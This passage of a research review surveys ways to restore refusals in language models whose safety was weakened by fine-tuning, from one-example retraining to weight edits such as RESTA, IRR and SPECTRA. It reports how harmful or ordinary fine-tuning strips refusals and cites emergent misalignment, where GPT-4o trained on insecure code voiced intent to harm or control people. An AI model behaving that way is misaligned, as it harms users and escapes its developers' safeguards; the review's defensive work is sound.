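The repair had almost no effect after training on 1,000 harmful examples. The amount of harmful data can't fully explain this, because the three sets came from different sources and Qwen3.5 recovered better from 500 harmful examples than from 100.

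The two papers are easier to compare on Llama 3.1 8B when the harmful data is mixed with an ordinary task, because both teams used the same three tasks (SQL, school mathematics and dialogue summaries). With 500 harmful examples in the mix, Zhang and colleagues report ASRs of at most 0.3% after the repair. Li and colleagues, who added their 500-example set, report 53% to 67%. The test sets and judges differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap of more than 50 points. *TRACE* also proposes a competing method, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Still, the two papers can't both be right about how reliable one example is in general.

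The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues damaged their models more deeply. ASR is a poor measure of depth because it can't go above 100%. Once a model answers nearly every harmful request, further training can move its weights further from the original without changing the ASR much. In the table, Llama had almost the same ASR after 500 harmful examples as after 1,000, but one safety example repaired much of the damage after 500 and almost none after 1,000.

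The same is true of damage from harmless data. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca. Training on 5,000 examples instead of 100 resulted in a slightly lower ASR (71.2% compared with 75.4%) but a much lower MMLU score (28.0 compared with 55.0). They repaired the damage from 100 examples with ten safety examples and the damage from 5,000 with fifty. Both repairs also worked on Qwen2.5 7B.

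Ten and fifty examples were enough for recovery, but fewer might also have worked, since the paper doesn't report that smaller numbers failed. The results also don't show that damage from harmless data is harder to repair than damage from harmful data, even though Zhang and colleagues needed only one example. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a rough comparison of how much training each repair used, because that product limits how far common optimisers can move each weight.

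| Repair | Updates | Learning rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, ten epochs | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Ten examples, five epochs | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Fifty examples, five epochs | 35 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

By this measure, the one-example repair took twice as much training as the ten-example repair. Using fewer examples mainly reduces the cost of collecting them, which was already small.

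Retraining on fifty examples generally didn't make the models much less useful either. Guo and colleagues tested the repair on eight damaged models, made from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with extra safety training. MMLU rose slightly in all eight, by 0.4 to 4.3 points. The exceptions were on BoolQ, where one Qwen model lost 13.0 points and the Llama model mentioned earlier lost 10.6. Both had received the larger amount of extra safety training, about 10,000 examples, and then full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples. In the matching models fine-tuned with LoRA, BoolQ fell by less than a point. A provider who fine-tunes with LoRA therefore has less damage to repair, and the repair seems to reduce the model's usefulness less.

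### Supervised or preference training

All the repairs above used supervised fine-tuning, without the rejected answers that preference training adds. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They damaged each model separately with six training methods, then repaired each damaged version with each of the same six. LoRA and three other methods were supervised and trained a small number of added parameters. The other two were the preference methods DPO and ORPO. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary supervised loss and needs no reference model.

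These repairs used much more data. The main repair set had 950 examples from the public dataset safe-rlhf, 50 for each of 19 categories of harm. A second set had 500 examples from hh-rlhf, in ten categories.

On Llama, DPO reduced unsafe answers the most, except in models damaged with LoRA or QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory. The team's explanation is that the preferred answer in these datasets only has to be safer than the rejected one, so the preferred answers vary widely and many are not plain refusals. Supervised training copies their wording and may pick up their style without the underlying preference for safety. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, which the team expects to generalise better to new requests.

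This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because the supervised methods used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the preference methods used 3 × 10⁻⁵. ORPO and DPO are a better comparison because they used the same learning rate. ORPO generally restored less safety than DPO.

DPO reduced usefulness mainly in Llama, while Gemma's scores stayed fairly stable. Supervised repair can reduce usefulness too. Repairing one Llama model with LoRA on the hh-rlhf set cut its average score on four usefulness tests from 77.5 to 55.8. The team attributes this to weaker instruction-following. In its earlier damage experiments, LoRA-trained Llama models had often failed to answer in the required format, which the tests count as wrong. Some of the loss may therefore be a formatting problem, though that would still affect a customer whose software expects a particular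 format.

Gemma 2 had resisted most of the attacks. It gave unsafe answers to only 2.2% of the test questions originally and 8.9% after the LoRA attack. Three of the repair methods, LoRA, QLoRA and ORPO, made such lightly damaged versions less safe.

The comparative data probably explains this too. All three methods imitate the preferred answers, and some of those answers may be less safe than what Gemma would have written. Random BeaverTails examples caused similar harm when researchers mixed them into fine-tuning data. Training on plain refusals should avoid the problem. Otherwise, a provider should measure a model's ASR before repairing it, because the repair may do more harm than good if the model still refuses nearly all harmful requests.

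The choice of data also affected how well damaged models recovered. Retraining a badly damaged Llama with ORPO on hh-rlhf lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%, while safe-rlhf worked much better. Explicit refusals of the requests that had damaged the model worked best, though a real provider usually wouldn't know which requests those were.

For a provider with only a few examples, supervised training on clear refusals is a better-tested choice than DPO. DPO needs an unsafe answer for every request, and it took the longest to train of the six methods. Neither Zhang team tried DPO with one or ten examples, so there is no evidence yet on whether it works well at that scale.

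### Repair after reasoning training

Developers train reasoning models to write out a chain of steps before they answer, and this training can make the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Repairing such a model is harder because its reasoning can contain harmful content even when its final answer is a refusal, and because the repair may make the model worse at reasoning. STAR-1, an earlier method, fine-tunes models on 1,000 curated examples of reasoning about safety.

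Latif and colleagues used 30 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless, to repair VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B. The prompts come without example answers to imitate. In each round, another language model grades the answers from 30 randomly altered copies of VibeThinker-3B, and the method moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. An extra term pulls the weights back towards their starting values.

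The grader scores harmfulness from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). For a harmful request, the reward is

r = 0.75 · (5 − g_answer)/4 + 0.25 · (5 − g_reasoning)/4

where g_answer and g_reasoning are the scores for the final answer and the reasoning. A flat refusal therefore earns at least 0.75, but it earns the full reward only if the reasoning is harmless too. For a harmless request, the reward rises with the helpfulness of the answer, so refusing everything would earn at most half of the available reward on this training set. During training, the model also receives a system prompt that tells it to refuse harmful requests. Without this prompt, some requests might never produce a safe answer for the method to reward. The team removed it for the final test.

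The repair lowered the share of unsafe responses, counting both reasoning and answers, from 15.4% to 9.9%. Qwen2.5-3B, the model before reasoning training, scored 10.5%. With that model as the original, the recovered share is 5.5/4.9, or 1.12. These scores are averages over two test sets. The repaired model was safer than Qwen2.5-3B on AILuminate (4.6% compared with 5.5%) but slightly less safe on SORRY-Bench (15.3% compared with 14.6%).

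Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the share of unsafe responses fell only to 13.8%, and the difference from the damaged model was within the margin of error. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, left the unsafe share at 15.2% despite using 1,000 prompts, and lowered mathematics accuracy to 88.0%. The training budgets differed too much to show that GRPO is generally worse.

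The whole run generated 90,000 answers for grading, compared with 19,200 for GRPO. The evidence comes from only one training run on one model, and the same language model graded the answers in both training and testing. The reward discourages refusing harmless requests, but the team didn't test for over-refusal on a separate set and names testing on XSTest as a necessary next step.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

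A small amount of data can also reverse emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes a model behave maliciously on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code. They measured it by asking the model 44 questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and counting answers that showed intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

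The team then trained the misaligned model on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each (140 in total, although the paper reports 120), only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, a single ambiguous case. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though health is unrelated to the code that caused the misalignment.

After 180 updates, some bad behaviours still hadn't fully returned to their original levels on a wider set of tests. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour and leaves more of the original habit in place.

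This differs from restoring refusal, because the test questions are mostly ordinary and none of the repair examples taught the model to refuse. The team also found that a version of GPT-4o with no training to refuse harmful requests showed no general malice before the damage, and became misaligned in much the same way after it. Malice therefore neither follows from a lack of refusals nor requires a model to have lost them.

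Harmless data also affects the two problems differently. Training on correct code and health advice reversed emergent misalignment, while training on harmless Alpaca examples removed the refusals from the models that Guo and colleagues studied. A provider who sees a misaligned model recover after ordinary training still has to test its refusals separately, because the same training may have weakened them.

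## Repairing the weights directly

A provider who repairs models by retraining needs a training run for every customer's copy, even if each run takes only a minute. The alternative is to calculate the repair from the weights. If θ₀ and θ* are again the original and damaged weights, fine-tuning added the update

Δ = θ* − θ₀

The weight update from fine-tuning contains both the skill the customer paid for and the damage to refusal. The simplest repairs apply one formula to every weight. More selective methods try to identify the weights responsible for the damage, and two methods from 2026 edit whole weight matrices without training. Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with a few smaller models and one of 13 billion.

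### Adding a safety vector

In task arithmetic, researchers subtract one model's weights from another's and add the difference to a third model. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, applied this idea to safety. Their method, RESTA, assumes that fine-tuning adds a useful task update t and takes away some multiple c of a safety vector v:

θ* = θ₀ + t − c·v

The repair adds the vector back, scaled by a factor γ:

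θ_restored = θ* + γ·v = θ₀ + t − (c − γ)·v

If γ equals c, the damage cancels and the skill remains. Nobody knows c in advance, and real damage may not lie exactly along v, so in practice γ is a setting to tune. The team used γ = 0.5 throughout.

To get v, Bhardwaj and colleagues made a deliberately unsafe copy of the original model by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers, then set v = θ₀ − θ_unsafe. They made one vector for LoRA and another for full fine-tuning, and reused them for every task. A more obvious method is to subtract the weights from before safety training from the weights after it, but that difference would usually mix safety with helpfulness because developers tend to train for both at the same time.

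They tested RESTA on Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code, and mathematics. The table shows the average percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe. CatQA is the team's own set of 550 harmful questions.

| Test questions | Fine-tuning | Original | Damaged | Restored | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three existing sets | LoRA | 1.5 | 18.6 | 5.1 | 0.79 |
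| Three existing sets | All weights | 1.5 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| CatQA | LoRA | 2.2 | 33.6 | 12.2 | 0.68 |
| CatQA | All weights | 2.2 | 22.2 | 4.3 | 0.89 |

The abstract gives only the averages for the three existing sets, where the results look better. The perfect score in the second row is also slightly too high. Averaging the individual tasks in the paper's tables gives about 10.9% before the repair and 2.0% after it, which makes the recovered share 0.95.

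CatQA should, if anything, have been the easier test, because the 100 questions used to make the safety vector came from it. The repair was even weaker on translations of CatQA. After LoRA fine-tuning, the recovered share was 0.60 in Vietnamese and 0.44 in Chinese.

### Averaging with the original weights

Merging does without the unsafe copy. It takes a weighted average of the original and damaged models:

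θ_merged = (1 − μ)·θ₀ + μ·θ* = θ₀ + μ·Δ

With μ = 1 the model stays damaged, and with μ = 0 it reverts to the original model and loses the new skill. Values in between shrink the whole update, including its useful part.

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA on four harmless tasks. They chose μ using only task performance, so they needed no safety data. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on HEx-PHI.

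| Task | Original | Damaged | Merged | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1.2 | 14.8 | 6.4 | 0.62 |
| Medical advice | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 | 0.92 |
| Code | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 0.71 |
| Tool use | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.45 |

Merging didn't lower the score on any of the four tasks, and it slightly raised it on two. On medical advice, the best μ was around 0.5 or 0.6, so the model kept its skill with roughly half of the update. Fine-tuning had probably moved the weights further than the task required. SLERP and DARE, which are more elaborate merging methods, left the medical model's ASR at 23% to 24%.

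Results for two other models show that ASR doesn't change linearly between the original and fine-tuned weights. Llama 3.1 8B's ASR rose from 5.9% to 9.8% after medical fine-tuning and fell to 1.9% after merging, which made the merged model safer than either of the two that were averaged. Gemma 2B's ASR rose from 3.0% to 7.0%, then fell to 4.6%.

### An example with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the trade-off. Suppose the first weight controls the new skill and the second controls refusal. Fine-tuning moves the model from (0, 0) to (10, −6), so it gains ten units of skill and loses six units of refusal.

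The provider trains an unsafe copy, which ends up at (2, −8). Its first weight moves slightly because training on harmful answers also changes how the model answers questions in general. The safety vector is therefore (0, 0) − (2, −8) = (−2, 8), and adding it removes some of the model's skill.

| Repair | Resulting weights | Skill kept | Refusal compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, −6) | 100% | 6 below |
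| Safety vector, γ = 0.5 | (9, −2) | 90% | 2 below |
| Safety vector, γ = 0.75 | (8.5, 0) | 85% | Equal |
| Safety vector, γ = 1 | (8, 2) | 80% | 2 above |
| Merging, μ = 0.5 | (5, −3) | 50% | 3 below |
| Merging, μ = 0 | (0, 0) | 0% | Equal |

A larger γ increases refusal but reduces skill further, and above 0.75 the model becomes stricter than it was originally. With a safety vector of (0, 8), which leaves the first weight unchanged, the same repair would not reduce skill. Merging looks poor in this example because skill is proportional to the first weight, but Farn and colleagues found that real models kept their skill with half the update applied.

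Models lose very different amounts of skill with RESTA. In a test on the Chinese model, Bhardwaj and colleagues raised γ to 1 and restored the original level of safety with little loss of skill. Other teams that used RESTA as a baseline got worse results. In one case, a 1.1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 15.1% to 2.9%.

### Resetting selected weights

If only some weights are damaged, a repair could leave the others unchanged. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, look for the damaged weights with a method called IRR, which scores each weight in two ways.

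The first score compares the fine-tuning update with the safety vector. Weight i becomes a candidate for repair if the two have opposite signs, or if either is zero:

Δᵢ · vᵢ ≤ 0

Fine-tuning then moved the weight away from safety. The second score measures how much the weight matters for refusal in the original model:

Fᵢ = average of ( ∂ log p(refusal | harmful request) / ∂θᵢ )²

This is an estimate of the weight's Fisher information. It is large if a small change to the weight would noticeably change the probability of a refusal. IRR resets the candidates with the highest Fᵢ to their original values. The invented example below has four weights, and IRR resets the top half of the candidates.

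| Weight | Update Δᵢ | Safety vector vᵢ | Product | Importance Fᵢ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.06 | 9 | Reset |
| B | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.04 | 1 | Keep |
| C | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.10 | 8 | Keep |
| D | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.03 | 2 | Keep |

Weight B moved in the unsafe direction but hardly affects refusal. Weight C affects refusal a lot, but fine-tuning moved it in the safe direction.

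Resetting A may also remove some of the customer's skill, so IRR adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. For each weight i that it resets, it adds

−( Δᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ ) · (column i of H⁻¹)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which captures how the effect of one weight depends on the others. The adjustment shifts the weights that can best make up for the change. In the team's tests, leaving out the adjustment did little harm. Choosing the weights at random, or skipping the sign test, reduced skill much more for the same gain in safety.

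The table compares IRR with RESTA on Llama 2 7B after full fine-tuning. Unsafe answers are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

| Task | Measure | Damaged | RESTA | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Unsafe answers (%) | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Mathematics | Task score | 43.1 | 41.9 | 42.9 |
| Code | Unsafe answers (%) | 30.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Code | Task score | 19.0 | 14.9 | 19.0 |
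| Chinese | Unsafe answers (%) | 10.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chinese | Task score | 36.9 | 33.0 | 37.1 |

Both methods restored nearly all of the lost safety, and IRR's advantage is that it also kept the skill. Safe LoRA, which projects the update onto directions it treats as safe, left only 0.1% of answers unsafe but cut the mathematics score from 43.1 to 22.6. A low rate of unsafe answers proves little by itself, because going back to the original model would also have given an excellent safety result.

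IRR needs more data than RESTA did. Wu and colleagues trained the unsafe copy on 1,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, then had the original model write refusals to the same questions, which they used to compute the importance scores. The method also worked on Llama 3 8B with LoRA, and on a model whose mathematics data included 1,000 harmful examples. For models trained on harmful data, they added a version that keeps resetting weights after it runs out of candidates. The sign test may therefore miss some damage when the data is harmful.

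Antidote, a related method, prunes parameters it identifies as harmful, according to Wu and colleagues. Pruning a weight also removes whatever it did before fine-tuning, whereas IRR removes only the change made by fine-tuning.

### Finding the damage without an unsafe copy

In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) also reset a small share of the weights, but they need only a set of harmful prompts. They run 256 such prompts through the original model and the damaged one, and record the last token's hidden state two thirds of the way through the layers. They then average these states for each model, which gives the vectors d₀ (original) and d* (damaged). The aim is to make the two vectors point in the same direction, so the loss is −cos(d₀, d*).

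For each weight, the method computes the gradient g of this loss. It restores the original value w₀ only if

g · (w* − w₀) > 0

Gradient descent moves a weight in the opposite direction to its gradient. If w* is above w₀ and g is positive, descent would lower the weight towards its original value, w₀, so the method can restore that value. If descent would move the weight further from w₀, the method leaves it unchanged. Among the eligible weights, it restores the 0.2% with the largest gradients. It does this for up to 20 rounds, so it changes at most 4% of the weights.

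An optional rollback step protects the model's skill at the customer's task. If the task score drops by more than 5%, the method starts again and reverses a fifth of the restored weights in each round. This step requires measuring the task score, which a company that sells fine-tuning as a service may not be able to do.

The team tested the repair on 125 damaged models, made from five originals with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Some were trained on only harmless task data, while others had up to 1,500 harmful examples mixed in. The repair lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 33.25% to 1.74% and reduced task performance by 2.93%.

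The five originals averaged 3.7%, so the recovered share is 1.07 and the restored models were, on average, stricter than the originals. As with the one-example repair, this could be an improvement or a sign of over-refusal. The recovery prompts and test questions both came from BeaverTails, but the team found that using fewer prompts or categories made little difference, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on close coverage of the test.

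### Learned masks and transplants

Merging and resetting are both special cases of a more general formula:

θ_restored = θ₀ + m ⊙ Δ

Here m contains one number between 0 and 1 for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Merging uses the same number for every weight. A reset uses 0 for the weights it restores and 1 for the rest.

In *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use SOMF to learn these numbers. They train the mask with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, while the original weights and the update stay fixed. They describe the goal as realignment without safety fine-tuning, but the method is in effect safety training with a limit on how far each weight can move.

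The results depended strongly on the test questions. A language model compared each model's answers with those of a base model to produce a preference score for harmlessness. On CatQA, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.2 originally, 37.2 after LoRA fine-tuning and 77.1 after the repair, which recovered 102% of the lost score. On questions from BeaverTails, the scores were 52.8, 8.4 and 33.7, a recovery of 57%. The study's other model, TinyLlama, has 1.1 billion parameters and recovered 96% of its lost score on BeaverTails. Its mathematics accuracy fell to 2.9% with RESTA, while SOMF kept it at about 15%.

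The same group later developed NLSR, which takes replacement parts from a donor that is stricter than the original model. Yi, Zheng and colleagues, in *NLSR*, build the donor from two sets of LoRA weights:

W_donor = W_pref + β · (W_pref − W_SFT)

W_SFT comes from supervised fine-tuning and W_pref from preference training. The difference between them is a kind of safety vector, and β = 0.9 moves the donor past W_pref in the same direction by 0.9 times that difference. NLSR then finds the fifth of the LoRA parameters that matter most for safety, compares them layer by layer with the donor's, and copies the donor's values into the layers that differ most.

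On Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 1,000 sentiment examples, 5% of them harmful, NLSR lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 56.6% to 20.4% without reducing accuracy. Transplanting randomly chosen parameters lowered it only to 46.1%. Using β to make the donor stricter also helped, lowering the rate on a news classification task from 44.4% to 29.9%. The main results table gives 19.7% for the same task at what appear to be the same settings, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

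NLSR's results also depended on how the team had aligned the original model. With three of the four preference methods, NLSR brought unsafe answers down to around 20% or less. When the original had only supervised safety training, the rate fell from 53.3% to 46.6%. The team attributes this smaller drop to supervised training putting less safety into the parameters that NLSR transplants, which leaves less to restore.

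### Between editing and training

A method from 2026 sits close to the boundary with retraining. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, use a set of harmful examples and a set of harmless ones. They push the weights in the direction that makes the harmful text less probable, but hold back where this would disturb the harmless examples:

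change in weights = H⁻¹ · ∇L_harmful

∇L_harmful is the gradient of the loss on the harmful examples, and H is the Hessian of the loss on the harmless ones. Suppose two weights both have a gradient of 1, but the harmless loss curves ten times as sharply for the second weight. The first weight moves by 1 and the second by only 0.1. Computing H for a whole model would be impractical, so the team approximates its inverse and works only with LoRA parameters.

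The method makes harmful answers less probable but doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so it relies on the original refusals surviving fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Because the method computes gradients on harmful examples, it has more in common with retraining than the two repairs below do.

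### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

A model's hidden states differ systematically between harmful and harmless prompts. The average difference is called the refusal direction, r, because adding it to the hidden states makes a model refuse and removing it makes the model comply. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, a method that takes this direction from the original model and writes it into the damaged model's weights.

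If every output of a layer moved towards refusal, the model would refuse harmless requests too. SPECTRA therefore runs harmful prompts through the damaged model and finds the few directions in which a layer's output varies most. Let Π be the projection that keeps only the part of an output lying in those directions. For a weight matrix W, the edit is

W′ = W + α · r rᵀ Π W

where α sets the strength. An input that used to produce the output h now produces

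h′ = h + α · (rᵀ Π h) · r

The number in brackets scales how much refusal the edit adds. If r has length 1, α is 0.5 and a harmful prompt gives rᵀΠh = 2, the edit adds 1 unit of refusal. For a harmless prompt with rᵀΠh = 0.1, it adds only 0.05 units.

The edit amplifies a signal that the layer already produces, so it would do nothing if fine-tuning had reduced rᵀΠh to zero. In the medical version of Llama 2, the signal had fallen by only about a quarter. Almost all of that loss came from earlier layers sending a weaker signal, which SPECTRA's edit compensates for in a later layer.

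The team used public models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) before and after the repair, on 100 AdvBench requests and on harmful requests from each model's field.

| Model | AdvBench (%) | Own field (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 0 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 0 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 0 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
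| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 1 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 21 → 0 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

Only the Gemma finance model had become much less likely to refuse ordinary harmful requests, so it is the only clear case of restoration on AdvBench. The improvements in each model's own field are useful, but the comparison leaves out the original models, which may also have answered some of the harmful requests in these fields. If so, SPECTRA added safety that the original models lacked. Much of the other evidence for the method concerns adversarial attacks.

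SPECTRA changed the rate of false refusals on 1,000 Alpaca instructions by −0.8 to +1.3 points, whereas five competing methods raised it by 7.5 to 94 points on average. This is good evidence that SPECTRA doesn't make models refuse indiscriminately, though XSTest would be a harder test. The Gemma finance model gained the most safety but lost 5 points on the BoolQ reading test.

The method needs no gradient updates, but someone still has to choose α, the number of directions in Π and the layer to edit. Chhabra and colleagues tuned α and the number of directions separately for each model.

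### Cutting noise from the update

DG-Hard, introduced in *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026), uses no prompts. It is based on the idea that a fine-tuning update contains a strong, simple pattern that carries the new skill, plus noise that accumulates over many small training steps. The noise doesn't help with the task, so there is no training pressure to remove it, but it can still disturb other abilities, including refusal.

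To separate the two, they take the update to each weight matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. This rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that measures its strength. Random matrix theory predicts how large the singular values of pure noise can be. For a square matrix, the method keeps only patterns with a singular value above

τ ≈ 2.858 × the median singular value

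If the singular values were 20, 9, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the median would be 2 and the threshold about 5.7. The method would keep the two strongest patterns, delete the other five, and add the result back to the original weights. Real matrices have thousands of singular values, and the multiplier depends on the matrix's shape when it is rectangular.

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B on harmless tasks, then measured how often the models refused harmful requests from HarmBench. Winogrande consists of pronoun puzzles, while WikiQA and MedQA contain general and medical questions.

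| Model and task | Original (%) | Damaged (%) | Restored (%) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, Winogrande | 96.0 | 81.0 | 94.5 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, WikiQA | 97.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | No loss |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MedQA | 95.0 | 99.5 | 91.5 | No loss |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Winogrande | 88.0 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WikiQA | 87.5 | 84.5 | 87.5 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MedQA | 87.5 | 79.0 | 84.0 | 0.59 |

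In three of the four cases where fine-tuning had weakened refusal, the repair only partly restored it. When Qwen had been fine-tuned on MedQA, the repair left it refusing slightly less than either the original or the fine-tuned model.

The most interesting result is for Qwen fine-tuned on WikiQA, which refused every harmful request but also refused 15.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2.8%. DG-Hard reduced this to 4.0%. A repair that pushes a model towards refusal would probably have made the over-refusal worse, but DG-Hard removes weak weight changes regardless of their direction.

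DG-Hard also kept 97.3% of the score on the customer's task, about the same as simple merging. It preserved more of the incidental improvements on other tests (73% compared with 56%). The team did not compare the two methods on safety.

The method's logic implies two limits that the experiments didn't test. First, if the customer's data contains harmful examples, the model learns to comply with harmful requests, and DG-Hard probably keeps this behavior as one of the strong patterns. Second, a LoRA update has only a few nonzero singular values, so the median is zero and, apart from rounding errors, DG-Hard has nothing below the threshold to cut. Many providers fine-tune with LoRA, so this rules out a large share of practical cases.

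### What "no safety data" means

Several of these methods have labels such as "training-free" or "no-cost", which usually describe only the last step, when the provider applies the repair to a customer's model. The table lists what each method needs besides the original and damaged weights, and the model sizes it was tested on.

| Method | Additional requirements | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
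| RESTA | Unsafe copy, trained on 100 harmful answers | 7 |
| Merging | Task examples for choosing μ | 2 and 8 |
| IRR | Unsafe copy, trained on 1,000 harmful answers, and refusals to the same questions | 7 and 8 |
| Resetting by gradient sign | 256 harmful prompts, plus harmless prompts and a task test for the rollback | 2, 7 and 13 |
| SOMF | Pairs of safe and unsafe answers | 1.1 and 7 |
| NLSR | Strict donor, made from 2,000 preference examples | 8 |
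| Curvature-aware repair | Harmful and harmless examples | 7 and 8 |
| SPECTRA | Harmful and harmless prompts | 7 and 9 |
| DG-Hard | Nothing | 3 and 4 |

NLSR is the clearest case of a repair that depends on earlier training. Yi and colleagues call it training-free, but its donor comes from weights that they trained on 2,000 examples of safety preferences. RESTA's addition takes almost no compute, but someone first has to train a model to answer harmful questions. SPECTRA is described more narrowly and accurately, as avoiding only safety data from the customer's field.

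Using the data earlier lets a provider make one safety vector or one donor and use it for every customer who starts from the same original model. This saves a training run for each copy. But these methods don't generally need less data than retraining, which in the best case restored safety with a single example.

Merging and DG-Hard come closest to using no safety data, because the original weights already reflect the developer's safety training. Neither method helps someone who has only the damaged model and doesn't know which original it came from. They also can't add safety that the original lacked.

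The evidence on model size is weaker, because none of these experiments went above 13 billion parameters. Farn and colleagues and Bhardwaj and colleagues both name larger models as an open question. Abro and Tahir estimate that DG-Hard would take hours on a model with a trillion parameters, but they don't estimate whether the repair would work at that size.

### A repair that leaves the weights alone

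*HyperSafe*, the classifier that sends harmful prompts to a refusal, restores safety in the answers that users receive but does not repair the model's weights. Whether the model's safety has been "restored" therefore depends on whether it is judged by its answers or its weights.

Merging, resetting and DG-Hard return at least some of the damaged weights to their original values or close to them. Like HyperSafe, SPECTRA works as a gate that responds to harmful prompts, and it leaves the earlier layers, where the signal weakened, unchanged.

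SPECTRA's gate is part of the weights, so unlike HyperSafe's classifier, it stays with them when they leave the provider's servers. This hardly matters for a company that serves the model only through its own website. But for a developer who publishes the weights, HyperSafe restores safety only in the developer's own service, not in the copies other people download.

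## Why so few examples are enough

In the best results, training on a single refusal example repairs a model that had almost stopped refusing. The usual explanation is that fine-tuning disconnects a model's knowledge of harm from its refusals without erasing that knowledge, so the repair only has to reconnect the two. Many of the recovery results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that refusal is easy to teach to almost any model. Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

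### The disconnection account

Guo and colleagues give a detailed version of this account. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to represent harmful subjects, and that safety training adds a route from these representations to a refusal. Fine-tuning then disturbs the route close to the output and leaves the representations largely intact. For this to explain why a few examples are enough, three things should be true:

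1. The damaged model still represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones.
2. The weight change that restores refusal lies in a small number of directions, so one example can supply most of it.
3. Refusal works like a simple switch between answering and declining, so there is little to relearn.

The account would also explain why fine-tuning damages refusal more than other skills. Training on 100 Alpaca examples lowered one Llama 3.1 8B model's score on science questions from 90.9 to 77.4. The same training raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to 59.6% in one version with extra safety training and from 0% to 85.7% in another. The examples don't have to resemble harmful data. Training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful training data still raised the ordinary Llama's ASR to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples.

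To find where the route breaks, Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals are to changes in each weight matrix. They computed

F = average of g gᵀ, where g = ∇ log p(refusal | harmful request)

This is the full Fisher matrix. IRR uses its diagonal to score individual weights. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, measures the curvature in the most sensitive direction. A small step of length a in that direction changes the model's refusals by about ½λa², measured as KL divergence. If λ becomes 11 times larger, a step about a third as long has the same effect.

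Extra safety training reduced λ by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then left λ low in the middle layers but increased it by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix. The same measurement for science questions increased by a factor of only 1.2. The team concludes that refusal depends on a narrow route through the last layers, and that fine-tuning makes this route fragile.

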